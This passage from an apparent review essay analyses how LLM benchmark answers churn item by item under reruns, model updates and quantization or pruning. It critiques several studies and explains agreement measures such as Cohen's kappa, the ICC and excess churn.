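The index applies one average error to every item. That may be reasonable for patients who all fill in the same questionnaire, but the error on a benchmark item depends on its success probability. Items that a model always or never solves have no error, and they lower the average. For an item with a success probability of 0.5, the typical difference between two sets of ten answers is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.22, well above the 0.085 in the formula.

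The index should wrongly flag an unchanged item about 5% of the time. Treating the ten answers as independent gives these rates instead:

| Success probability in both versions | Chance that the shares differ by 0.2 or more |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

For an item at 0.5, the cut-off would have to be five answers out of ten to bring the error rate below 5%.

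The paper's reliability figures imply that *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) averages about 0.057 for the Llama models and 0.018 for the Qwen models. If neither family had changed, the index would still have flagged roughly 10 to 15% of the Llama items and 4 or 5% of the Qwen items. Chance could therefore account for half or more of the 21.3% reported for Llama, but only a small part of the 28.0% reported for Qwen.

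Cacioli acknowledges that the method uses a single average error, and reports that even more changes were flagged with separate errors for items of different difficulty. But separate errors lower the cut-off for items near 0 and 1, so the higher total doesn't show that the method handles items near 0.5 correctly.

The study's permutation test doesn't solve the problem either. It appears to swap the version labels on whole sets of ten answers, which can turn a gain into a loss but can't change how many items the index flags. The paper's reported limit of 299 for Qwen fits this reading. If each of the 560 changed items were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the count in a given direction would exceed about 299 only 5% of the time. Such a test can show that gains outnumber losses, but not that the changes exceed rerun noise.

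Some percentages in the paper are higher because they exclude items. Cacioli dropped items that were at 0 or 1 in both versions, which left 952 items for Llama and 652 for Qwen. The 560 changed Qwen items are 28.0% of the full benchmark but 85.9% of the items that remained.

The Llama figures for the remaining items also conflict. The paper gives the changed share as 62.1% (591 items) in one place and 44.7% (426 items) in another. The full-benchmark figure of 21.3% is safer to quote because it matches the 426 items used for the reported shift sizes and doesn't depend on which items Cacioli dropped. It may still be too low, because the paper also reports that 56.4% of the 952 items, or about 537, shifted by at least 0.2, and all of them should have met the index's cut-off.

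The difficulty results also need careful interpretation. Items that Llama 3 seldom solved mostly improved, and items it nearly always solved mostly got worse. But a score of 0 can only go up, and an item that scored well partly by luck will tend to score lower next time even if the model stays the same.

### What survives of the Llama and Qwen results

Chance alone does not explain the large shifts. About 300 of the 426 Llama items shifted by 0.4 or more, while chance would produce at most about 50 shifts of that size among the 2,000 items. Qwen also clearly changed in both directions. Of its 560 changes, 254 were losses on the index, and more than 200 of those would remain even if chance had produced 100 of the changes, split evenly between gains and losses.

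The differences between subjects are harder to explain by noise, which should affect gains and losses equally in every subject. But a decline in any one subject is less certain. Qwen 3 had 80 gains in law for every 100 losses. If a quarter of the changed items were law questions, it had about 62 gains and 78 losses. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a different set of law questions. Llama's decline in physics, with 66 gains per 100 losses, is somewhat better supported.

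Cacioli also compared the index with single runs at temperature zero for the Llama pair. Of the 425 items that the index flagged, 179 showed no change in the single runs. Cacioli concludes that single runs miss 42% of reliable changes, but an unknown number of the 179 were probably false alarms by the index. The abstract also misstates a result when it says that single runs "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items". Of the 329 items that changed in the single runs, the index didn't flag 83. Those 83 are 25% of the single-run changes, but only about 5% of the items that the index considered unchanged.

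### Fifty answers to each question

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, avoid the averaging problem by testing each item separately. In July and August 2026, they ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept reasoning effort at medium and changed only the model. The items came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and IFBench.

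They used Fisher's exact test to compare the two versions' counts of correct answers on each item. The test calculates how often counts at least as uneven would occur if both versions had the same success probability. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they tightened the cut-off to keep the expected share of false findings at 5% or less. An item also had to shift by at least 0.2 to count as reliably better or worse.

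| Update | Test | Net change | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
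| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. As a check, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each item, split them at random between two imaginary versions and repeated the whole analysis, 1,000 times. Unlike swapping whole sets of answers, this removes any real difference between the versions. In all nine rows, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. Some findings could still be false, because the method allows up to about 5% of them to be, or some 23 of the 457 changes in the table. The 457 also include repeats, because the last three rows compare the same models as the first six.

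The rates would be lower on many popular tests, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many items that the models got right only some of the time. On MMLU-Pro, only two of the 30 items they tried were of this kind.

They also picked one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model, to see what an ordinary single-run comparison would have found. Across the nine rows, the results were:

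| Verdict from 50 answers | Lost in the single run | Gained in the single run | No change in the single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 87 | 10 | 105 |
| Reliably better | 8 | 120 | 127 |
| Practically the same | 26 | 25 | 1,817 |
| Unclear | 54 | 66 | 255 |

The single run showed 175 losses, but only half were on items where the model had reliably got worse, and eight were on items where it had improved. The run also missed more than half of the 202 reliable losses. This is stronger evidence than Cacioli's for asking a question repeatedly before counting it as lost.

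Some losses were formatting failures. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that ignores certain surface details. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. This update would cause problems for a program that needs an exact format, though a person reading the same responses might not notice the change.

The losses could also be concentrated in one subject. GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA overall but 3.2 points lower on its 57 medical questions. With 50 answers per question, rerunning the test would typically change the medical score by about a point at most, so the decline on those questions is probably real. But 57 questions are too few to show that the model got worse at medicine. Sol scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the same questions.

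Toloka, an AI data company, found a similar conflict between tests in July 2026. Sol scored about four points below GPT-5.5 on Toloka's 711 business tasks, although it was ahead on seven of eight public agent tests. Some workflows went from reliable success to reliable failure. In two-thirds of the failures there, Sol took an unnecessary action or wrote a wrong value.

Developers usually report only a total for each category. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5's safety results this way and describes most declines from the previous version as not statistically significant. The score for handling hateful content shows why individual responses matter. It fell from 0.943 to 0.868, and OpenAI's investigation traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

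### Training that keeps old answers

A developer can try to train an updated model to lose fewer of the items that the old one answered correctly. Echterhoff and colleagues studied models with task adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize a base model for one job. A developer has to retrain the adapters when it replaces the base model. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag went from 72.74% to 72.91%, but the new version lost 10.27% of all items. It must have gained 10.44%, so churn was 20.7%. Some of this churn would presumably have occurred even if the researchers had retrained the adapter on the old base model.

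Their method, MUSCLE, starts with the new model's adapter and trains it further on the same task. At each token of the training text, it checks whether the adapter's top choice is correct. If so, the training pulls the adapter's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new model. If not, it pulls them towards those of the old model. The quantity to minimize is the average over all tokens of

*m* × *D*(old) + (1 − *m*) × *D*(new),

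where *m* is 1 if the top choice is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *D* measures how far the adapter's probabilities are from those of the old or new model. The finished model needs only the new base and one adapter. Several earlier methods, such as combining the outputs of old and new models, require both in memory.

| Update and test | Accuracy, old to new | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Items lost | Items lost with MUSCLE |
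|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% to 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% to 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 24.5% to 33.1% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% to 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |

The 40% reduction in the first row is the paper's headline result, but much of it comes from better accuracy. MUSCLE cut the error rate from 27.1% to 20.5%. If losses had fallen only in proportion to errors, they would have dropped to 7.8%, and that drop would be about 60% of the actual reduction. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both models.

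MUSCLE helped most when the old and new versions were about equally accurate. When the old model was very weak, as with Phi 1, which scored 3.4% on GSM8K, copying it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points and hardly reduced the losses. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test updates that change the model's token vocabulary, and they warn that the new model could inherit the old one's biases.

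Another approach is to merge models by combining their weights, but Harmon and colleagues found that it didn't reliably prevent losses. All these methods require access to the weights. Customers of a hosted model can only test a new version on their own tasks and put off switching until the provider retires the old one.

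## Compressing the model

Developers compress a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Unlike an update, which is meant to improve the model, compression is meant to keep its answers the same. Developers usually cite a benchmark score close to the original's as evidence that the answers haven't changed.

### Quantization and pruning

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer values, 256 at eight bits and 16 at four. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits but about 35 at four, so it needs far fewer GPUs. Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text.

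Sixteen values can't represent a whole network well, so the software usually splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Khan and Tiwari (2026) measured the effect of this grouping in *Sirius-Tiamat*, using a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options. Four-bit rounding changed 76% of the model's decisions when each weight matrix had a single scale, and 5.5% when each group of 32 weights had its own.

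Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. Some methods set the least important weights to zero, and others delete whole layers. When Khan and Tiwari shrank their model to about 600 megabytes, the best rounding method changed 1.5% of decisions and the best layer-deletion method changed 11.9%.

Release notes for compressed models often report "negligible degradation" because the score moved by a fraction of a point. Singh audited 16 such claims, and none was based on a margin set in advance. Inferring little damage from a steady score seems natural, because damage to the weights should destroy correct answers rather than create them.

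### Flips

Dutta and colleagues tested this assumption in 2024. They introduced the term "flips" for the losses and gains that compression causes, so their flip rate is the same as churn. They compressed five Llama 2 and Yi chat models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using up to six quantization schemes, and compared each compressed version with the 16-bit original on seven tests. The table shows some of their results on MMLU. GPTQ and AWQ are popular methods that run sample text through a model to decide how to round its weights, and bitsandbytes is a widely used software library.

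| Compression | Llama 2 7B: net change | Llama 2 7B: churn | Llama 2 70B: net change | Llama 2 70B: churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 points | 0.6% | −0.01 points | 0.3% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 points | 4.2% | −0.55 points | 3.3% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 points | 8.3% | −0.45 points | 4.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 points | 7.5% | −0.76 points | 4.1% |
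| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 points | 10.7% | −0.78 points | 5.7% |

Most of these small declines are probably real, though they are much smaller than the churn. With 4-bit GPTQ, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 2.4% of MMLU's 14,042 questions and gained 1.9%, a churn of 4.3%, while its score fell by about 0.5 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, that much churn would typically move the score by only 0.17 points.

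Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on GSM8K both before and after 8-bit compression, with churn of 12.4%. Of the test's 1,319 problems, the model's answers to 82 went from right to wrong, and its answers to another 82 went from wrong to right.

Flips were generally less common in larger models and on easier tests. Pruning had a similar effect to quantization. As Dutta and colleagues deleted more layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama, churn on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy stayed about the same.

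The study doesn't report reruns of an unchanged model, but its 8-bit GPTQ results serve as a rough control. In those results, churn on MMLU was at most 1.4% for any of the five models, including any rerun noise, so noise can explain only a small part of the 4 to 11% in the other rows for the smaller model. GSM8K has no such control, and its longer answers probably vary more. One of the six schemes, SmoothQuant, also ran on different serving software. In the Llama reruns of Kübler and colleagues, switching serving software alone changed 2.8% of items.

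Khan and Tiwari did measure the noise, by rerunning their uncompressed model with different batch sizes and item orders. None of its 2,294 decisions changed, so compression caused all the changes they counted. They counted answer changes rather than churn. Four-bit rounding with small groups changed 4.3% of decisions on items like those in the model's training data, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks, where the model did little better than guessing. A developer who checks a compressed model only on familiar tasks may therefore badly underestimate how often compression changes its answers on other tasks.

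### Why gains keep up with losses

The near-balance between gains and losses is puzzling at first. On a four-option question, any change to a correct answer is a loss, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. If every answer were equally likely to change, a model that got most questions right would lose far more than it gained.

Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more often than correct ones because the model chooses them with less confidence. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's top two options differed in probability by an average of 76 percentage points when the model was right and 43 when it was wrong. Four-bit GPTQ changed 3.7% of the model's correct answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones, or 2.3% and 3.5% of all answers.

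About two-thirds of the wrong answers that changed would have had to become right to match the losses. The published figures imply that about 54% did, well above the one-third expected from random guessing. This makes sense because answers tend to flip when the top two options are nearly tied. The correct option may then be about as likely to rank second as first, so swapping the two gains a correct answer almost as often as it loses one.

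### KL divergence and the case for measuring distance

Users generally want a compressed model to be a drop-in replacement for the original. Dutta and colleagues therefore argue that testers should report how much the compressed model's behaviour differs from the original's, as well as its accuracy. They propose two measures of this difference, flips and KL divergence.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares two probability distributions. If *P(x)* is the probability that the original model gives to token *x*, and *Q(x)* is the compressed model's probability for the same token, then

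*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P(x)* ln(*P(x)* / *Q(x)*),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows large if the compressed model gives very little probability to a token that was likely before. Dutta and colleagues average it over the tokens of every answer option and then over all the questions.

Suppose the original model splits its probability 55% to 45% between options A and B, and compression reverses the split. The answer changes from A to B, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. The divergence is also about 0.02 if compression moves a 60–40 split to 70–30, but the answer stays the same, so only the first shift can count as a flip.

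Flips and KL divergence ranked the MMLU results in almost the same order across models and compression schemes, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Flips are easier to explain and need only the marks for each item, whereas KL divergence requires the models' probabilities. But flips can miss large changes in confidence. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from a model, only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar items changed, but the average mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%.

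Perplexity, another common check on compressed models, measures how well a model predicts a text. It depends on the average log-probability of the tokens, so improvements on some tokens can offset declines on others. Dutta and colleagues illustrated this by adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 while the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. Their example exaggerates the problem, because a real model's probabilities always add up to 1, and perplexity can stay constant under so much noise only if the altered probabilities do not.

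Dutta and colleagues also tried to show that users would notice the difference. They ran the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. After 4-bit compression with bitsandbytes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02, but the 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81.

The researchers attribute such rises to noise in GPT-4's grading, but noise can lower scores too. The largest Llama fell to 7.23 even with 8-bit GPTQ, which had changed almost none of its MMLU results. All 11 compressed versions of the two largest models scored below their originals, which suggests a real decline. But each model's compressed versions are compared with a single score for the original, and if noise raised that score, all of them would look worse.

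Dutta and colleagues also read the models' replies and found clear faults, such as a 4-bit model that didn't begin a story with the sentence it had been given. They call this reading subjective, and they treat flips only as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed. Kübler and colleagues likewise object to treating flips as proof that a model got worse.

### A survey of 1,707 comparisons

Singh looked for the same pattern in item-level results that others had published. The survey covers 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, each on one test or one part of a test. Most come from a public leaderboard's archive of 2023-era models that volunteers had compressed. The rest use one vendor's compressed versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Singh counted an item only if both models had received exactly the same prompt.

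| | Volunteers' models | Vendor's models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 | 1,707 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Median net change, up or down | 2.6 points | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Median churn divided by median net change | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Comparisons with a statistically significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% | 22.8% |

The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but 128 of these had churn. The median churn among all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a model with 7 billion parameters went from right to wrong on 34 of 198 geography questions and from wrong to right on 34 others.

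Exact ties are common on short tests. If churn is 12% on 100 items, and losses and gains are equally likely, the numbers of losses and gains will be equal about 12% of the time. In the survey, 8.5% of comparisons were ties.

The churn figures also include some changes that compression didn't cause. Singh accepted comparisons where the two models ran under different versions of the evaluation software, and the survey's data come from whatever runs people chose to publish.

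### Is churn five times the net change?

Singh puts churn at about five times the net change. The ratio is almost the same in both groups, so Singh concludes that the net change understates the disturbance from newer methods by the same multiple as it does for older ones. But the ratio depends heavily on the length of the test.

If losses and gains are equally likely, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √(churn / *N*), as it does for reruns. Half of the values in a bell curve lie within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre, so the median net change, ignoring its direction, is about

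0.67 × √(churn / *N*).

Dividing churn by this gives a ratio of about 1.5 × √(churn × *N*), or one and a half times the square root of the number of items that changed. With churn of 12%:

| Items in the test | Median net change from chance alone | Churn divided by net change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 points | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 51 |

The 100-item row closely matches the survey's median of 2.2 points. The survey's tests were short, though mostly longer than 100 items. In the volunteers' group, 1,311 of the 1,398 comparisons are on single MMLU subjects, which average 246 questions. With that many questions and churn of 13.7%, chance alone would give a median net change of 1.6 points, but the actual median was 2.6. A few very large subjects raise the average length, so chance probably accounts for somewhat more than 1.6 points. It can't account for the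 whole change, because more than a quarter of these comparisons show a significant difference, and chance would produce at most about 5%.

In the vendor's results, by contrast, chance could explain nearly all the net changes. Of the 309 comparisons, 192 are on parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and the one part whose length Singh mentions has 250 items. With 250 items and churn of 4.8%, chance would give a median net change of 0.9 points, which is what Singh found. Only 6.1% of the comparisons show a significant difference.

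The matching ratios therefore seem to be a coincidence. The volunteers' models had more churn, which would have raised their ratio, but they also had real changes in accuracy, which lowered it. On a test of 10,000 similar items, the vendor's models would probably show the same churn and a ratio of about 30. The churn figures are more useful than the ratio because they don't depend on test length in this way.

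### Choosing between two 4-bit methods

Singh also ran a controlled experiment comparing GPTQ and AWQ, both at four bits. Both methods run a calibration sample of text through the model before rounding. Singh drew five samples of 128 passages each from the same collection of web pages and used the same five for both methods. Singh then tested four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU and 1,000 GSM8K problems, for a total of eight combinations of model and test.

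For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, accuracy averaged 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ. Switching from GPTQ to AWQ lost correct answers on 9.12% of items and gained them on 8.54%, so 17.7% of items changed while accuracy fell by 0.58 points. Singh points out that this was the highest ratio of changed items to net change among the eight combinations.

In five of the eight, the higher-scoring method depended on the calibration sample. The table shows those five, along with the difference that chance would typically produce, calculated from churn and test length.

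| Model and test | GPTQ's lead over AWQ with each sample, in points | Typical chance difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | −2.9, −1.4, +1.2, −2.8, −0.3 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −1.6, −2.7, −4.7, +1.8, −1.4 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | +2.1, +1.5, −0.5, +2.3, +3.5 | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | +2.2, +1.6, −2.3, +0.2, +1.2 | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | +2.3, −1.5, −0.4, −3.6, −3.4 | 1.3 points |

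The two MMLU reversals are too large to be luck, so the calibration sample did change which method scored higher. The three GSM8K reversals are much weaker evidence. If two methods were equally good, five comparisons would include a reversal by chance 94% of the time. Singh likewise concludes that 1,000 problems were too few to measure most of the GSM8K differences reliably.

A developer who tries each method with one calibration sample could therefore easily pick the worse one. Singh found that the average over five samples was much more stable, though two of the GSM8K rankings remained uncertain.

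In these eight combinations, the median ratio of churn to net change was 12.7, compared with 3.9 in the survey when Singh calculated it the same way. Singh attributes the higher ratio to two compressed models resembling each other more than either resembles the original, so that their differences cancel more completely. That may be true, but the experiment also used longer tests, which would raise the ratio anyway. Its tests had 1,000 or 14,042 items, while most of those in the survey had a few hundred.

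### Facts lost after compression

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressed models forget facts. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.0% before compression. After mild compression, it gave wrong answers to between 22% and 35% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

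| Compression of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers that became wrong | As a share of all questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 22.3% | 5.8% | 19% |
| Pruning of 30% of individual weights | 22.6% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Deletion of 5% of layers | 35.0% | 9.1% | 39% |

Wu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers became right, so these losses alone don't measure churn. Among questions that a model originally got right, every change in correctness is a loss, so the results would look like forgetting even if gains on other questions offset the losses. If accuracy at these settings was stable, as the researchers say, the gains must have been nearly as large as the losses, and churn with 4-bit GPTQ would have been about 11 or 12%. They also don't report rerun noise, so some of the losses might have occurred without compression.

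The perplexity column also weakens the claim that standard measures missed the damage. The range of 22% to 35% applies only to this Llama model. Across all three models in the study, the mildest setting of each compression method turned between 7.5% and 56.5% of correct PopQA answers wrong.

Wu and colleagues report that the compressed models often remained confident in their new wrong answers. For 4-bit GPTQ, the median confidence in these answers was 0.50 to 0.60, depending on how well known the subject was. But they had adjusted the confidence values to match observed accuracy, so answers with a confidence of 0.5 should be right about half the time. Many of the lost answers were therefore on questions where the compressed model was unsure and flips are most likely.

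Unexpectedly, deleting 5% of the layers made the model lose a smaller share of its correct answers about the least-known subjects (19%) than about the others (38 to 40%). This pattern held in most PopQA comparisons but not on a second test of factual knowledge, where the loss rate was higher for well-known facts in only 48 of 105 comparisons.

The study also found opposing shifts on a test of gender stereotypes, which counts how often a model prefers the stereotypical version of a sentence. After 3-bit quantization with a method called OmniQuant, Llama's rate rose by about 6 points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 for those with female pronouns, while the overall rate barely changed. Shifts for single occupations were sometimes far larger. After one kind of pruning, the rate for female secretaries fell from 71.9% to 18.8%, while the overall rate fell by 2.2 points. Wu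 and colleagues chose this example because it was the largest of many, so its size is probably partly due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 14 to 78 points.

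## Measuring agreement item by item

Researchers who rerun, reprompt, update or compress a model usually report churn or something close to it. Churn counts the items that changed, but it doesn't show whether two conditions fail on the same items, or how many of the changes a plain rerun would have produced. Several other statistics measure these things, but most depend on the model's accuracy in ways that are easy to overlook.

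### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that are correct in both conditions or wrong in both. It equals 1 − churn, so churn of 10% means raw agreement of 90%.

High accuracy alone can produce high agreement. Two unrelated models that each score 95% will both be right on about 90% of items. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, for comparing the judgements of two people. Cohen's kappa is

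κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is raw agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected from two unrelated conditions with the same accuracies, *a* and *b*:

*pₑ* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Kappa is 1 if every item has the same result in both conditions, 0 if agreement is equal to chance, and negative if agreement is worse than chance.

Suppose churn is 10% and both accuracies are 70%. Then *pₑ* = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.32 / 0.42 = 0.76, which indicates strong agreement. If churn is still 10% but both accuracies are 95%, *pₑ* = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, and kappa is −0.005 / 0.095 = −0.05, which indicates no agreement beyond chance.

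Rewriting the formula as κ = 1 − churn / (1 − *pₑ*) shows why. Here 1 − *pₑ* is the churn expected between two unrelated conditions. At 70% accuracy, unrelated conditions would differ on 42% of items, so a churn of 10% is low. At 95% accuracy, they would differ on only 9.5%, so a churn of 10% is slightly more than chance.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain how to interpret kappa when two conditions have equal accuracy. A kappa of 0.76 would result if the second condition copied the first one's result on 76% of items and drew its other results at random with the same accuracy.

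### High agreement with a low kappa

Statisticians have long treated the second result above as a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes this case among its examples. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports a real case, in which three people classified 57 clinical trials as randomizing either individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly all the trials randomized individuals.

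Zec and colleagues recommend a different statistic, AC1, which replaces *pₑ* with 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of the two accuracies. When both accuracies are 95% and churn is 10%, AC1 is 0.89.

For benchmark results, the low kappa is arguably more informative than AC1. If two conditions each score 95% and differ on 10% of items, they never fail on the same item. Someone who wants one model to catch another's mistakes needs to know that, and AC1 doesn't show it. With the same 10% disagreement, AC1 would still be 0.83 if both accuracies were 70%, so it mostly repeats raw agreement.

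Kappa becomes unstable when there are few errors. On a 100-item test with five failures in each condition, kappa is −0.05 if no item fails in both conditions and 0.16 if one does. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe an older remedy, reporting agreement on the two outcomes separately. If *r*, *l*, *g* and *w* are the shares of items correct in both conditions, lost, gained, and wrong in both, then agreement on successes is 2*r* / (2*r* + *l* + *g*) and agreement on failures is 2*w* / (2*w* + *l* + *g*). In the 95% case these are 95% and 0%, which is clearer than kappa or AC1.

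Another problem is that unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. If an update raises accuracy from 70% to 90% without making any previously correct answer wrong, kappa is only 0.41, the highest value those two accuracies allow. If only one condition gets every item right, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both do, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

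A wider gap in accuracy can also raise kappa, even when churn is the same. Two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, translated into test scores, both have 40% churn. Accuracies of 60% and 70% give a kappa of 0.13, while 60% and 30% give 0.26. Kappa is therefore easiest to interpret when the two scores are close, which is also when comparing them is least informative.

### Lost items and shared successes

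The loss rate is the share of previously correct items that the model now gets wrong, *l* / *a*. Lucky guesses inflate it on multiple-choice tests, so Harmon and colleagues also calculate the most a model could forget, which is the share of items it knew without guessing. With *k* options per question, this share is (*ka* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

The Jaccard index compares the two sets of solved items. It is the number of items solved in both conditions divided by the number solved in at least one, or *r* / (*r* + *l* + *g*), so items solved in neither condition don't affect it.

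The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to repeated runs of one condition. It is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between items rather than between runs on the same item.

The table shows all of these for three invented tests of 20 items each. In each test, the model gets one item wrong that it used to get right, and one right that it used to get wrong.

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
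|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gained | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Accuracy, both times | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Churn | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Loss rate | 5% | 7% | 50% |
| Jaccard index | 90% | 87% | 33% |
| ICC, if the two results were reruns | −0.03 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

On the hard test, the 90% raw agreement consists almost entirely of shared failures. The model kept only one of its two successes, and both the loss rate and the Jaccard index reflect this. On the easy test, the Jaccard index is high, but two unrelated models with 95% accuracy would also agree on 90% of items. Kappa is highest on the medium test, although the model's results changed at least as much there as on the other two.

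### Repeated runs and the intraclass correlation

In the table, the ICC is almost the same as kappa, and for right-or-wrong marks this is no coincidence. Let *a* be the average of the items' success probabilities *pᵢ*. Two sources of variation add up to the total, *a*(1 − *a*). One is the variance of *pᵢ* across items, and the other is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is half the expected churn between two runs. Therefore

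ICC = 1 − churn / (2*a*(1 − *a*)),

which is kappa for two runs with equal accuracy. The small differences in the table come from a correction for the number of items.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. It describes two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with an ICC of 0.30. By the formula, two runs of the first agent would differ on about 13% of items, and two runs of the second on about 28%. When two agents have equal accuracy, the one with the higher ICC gives steadier results.

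When two models differ in accuracy, a higher ICC may not mean lower churn. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They interpret the higher ICC as greater consistency, but their figures imply that about 9% of GPT-4o's results change between two runs, compared with about 19% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 had the higher ICC because its success probabilities varied much more from question to question. The researchers do warn that a low ICC can reflect a lack of variation in difficulty.

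The number of runs also affects the estimate. For GPT-4o on those questions, the ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall probably comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the items' observed averages as the variance between items. With few runs, those averages also contain a lot of run-to-run noise. Subtracting the within-item variance divided by the number of runs from this variance removes most of the error, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a bias-corrected estimate of this kind. That paper compares agent configurations rather than items, and it warns against pooling raw scores from different tasks, because differences between the task averages would raise the ICC above its value on any single task.

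### Excess churn

None of these statistics separates the effect of a deliberate change from rerun noise. Excess churn does, and estimating it takes at least two runs of each condition on the same items:

1. Calculate the churn between two runs of the old condition, and do the same for the new one. The average of the two is the rerun noise.
2. Calculate the churn between each old run and each new run, and average these figures.
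3. Subtract the first average from the second.

If two runs of the old model differ on 10% of items, two runs of the new model differ on 8%, and an old run and a new run differ on 14%, excess churn is 14% minus the average of 10% and 8%, or 5%. This figure estimates the average squared shift in success probability. It could mean that 5% of items went from always solved to never solved or the reverse, or that 20% of items shifted by 0.5. Instability, which doesn't square the shifts, would be 5% in the first case and 10% in the second.

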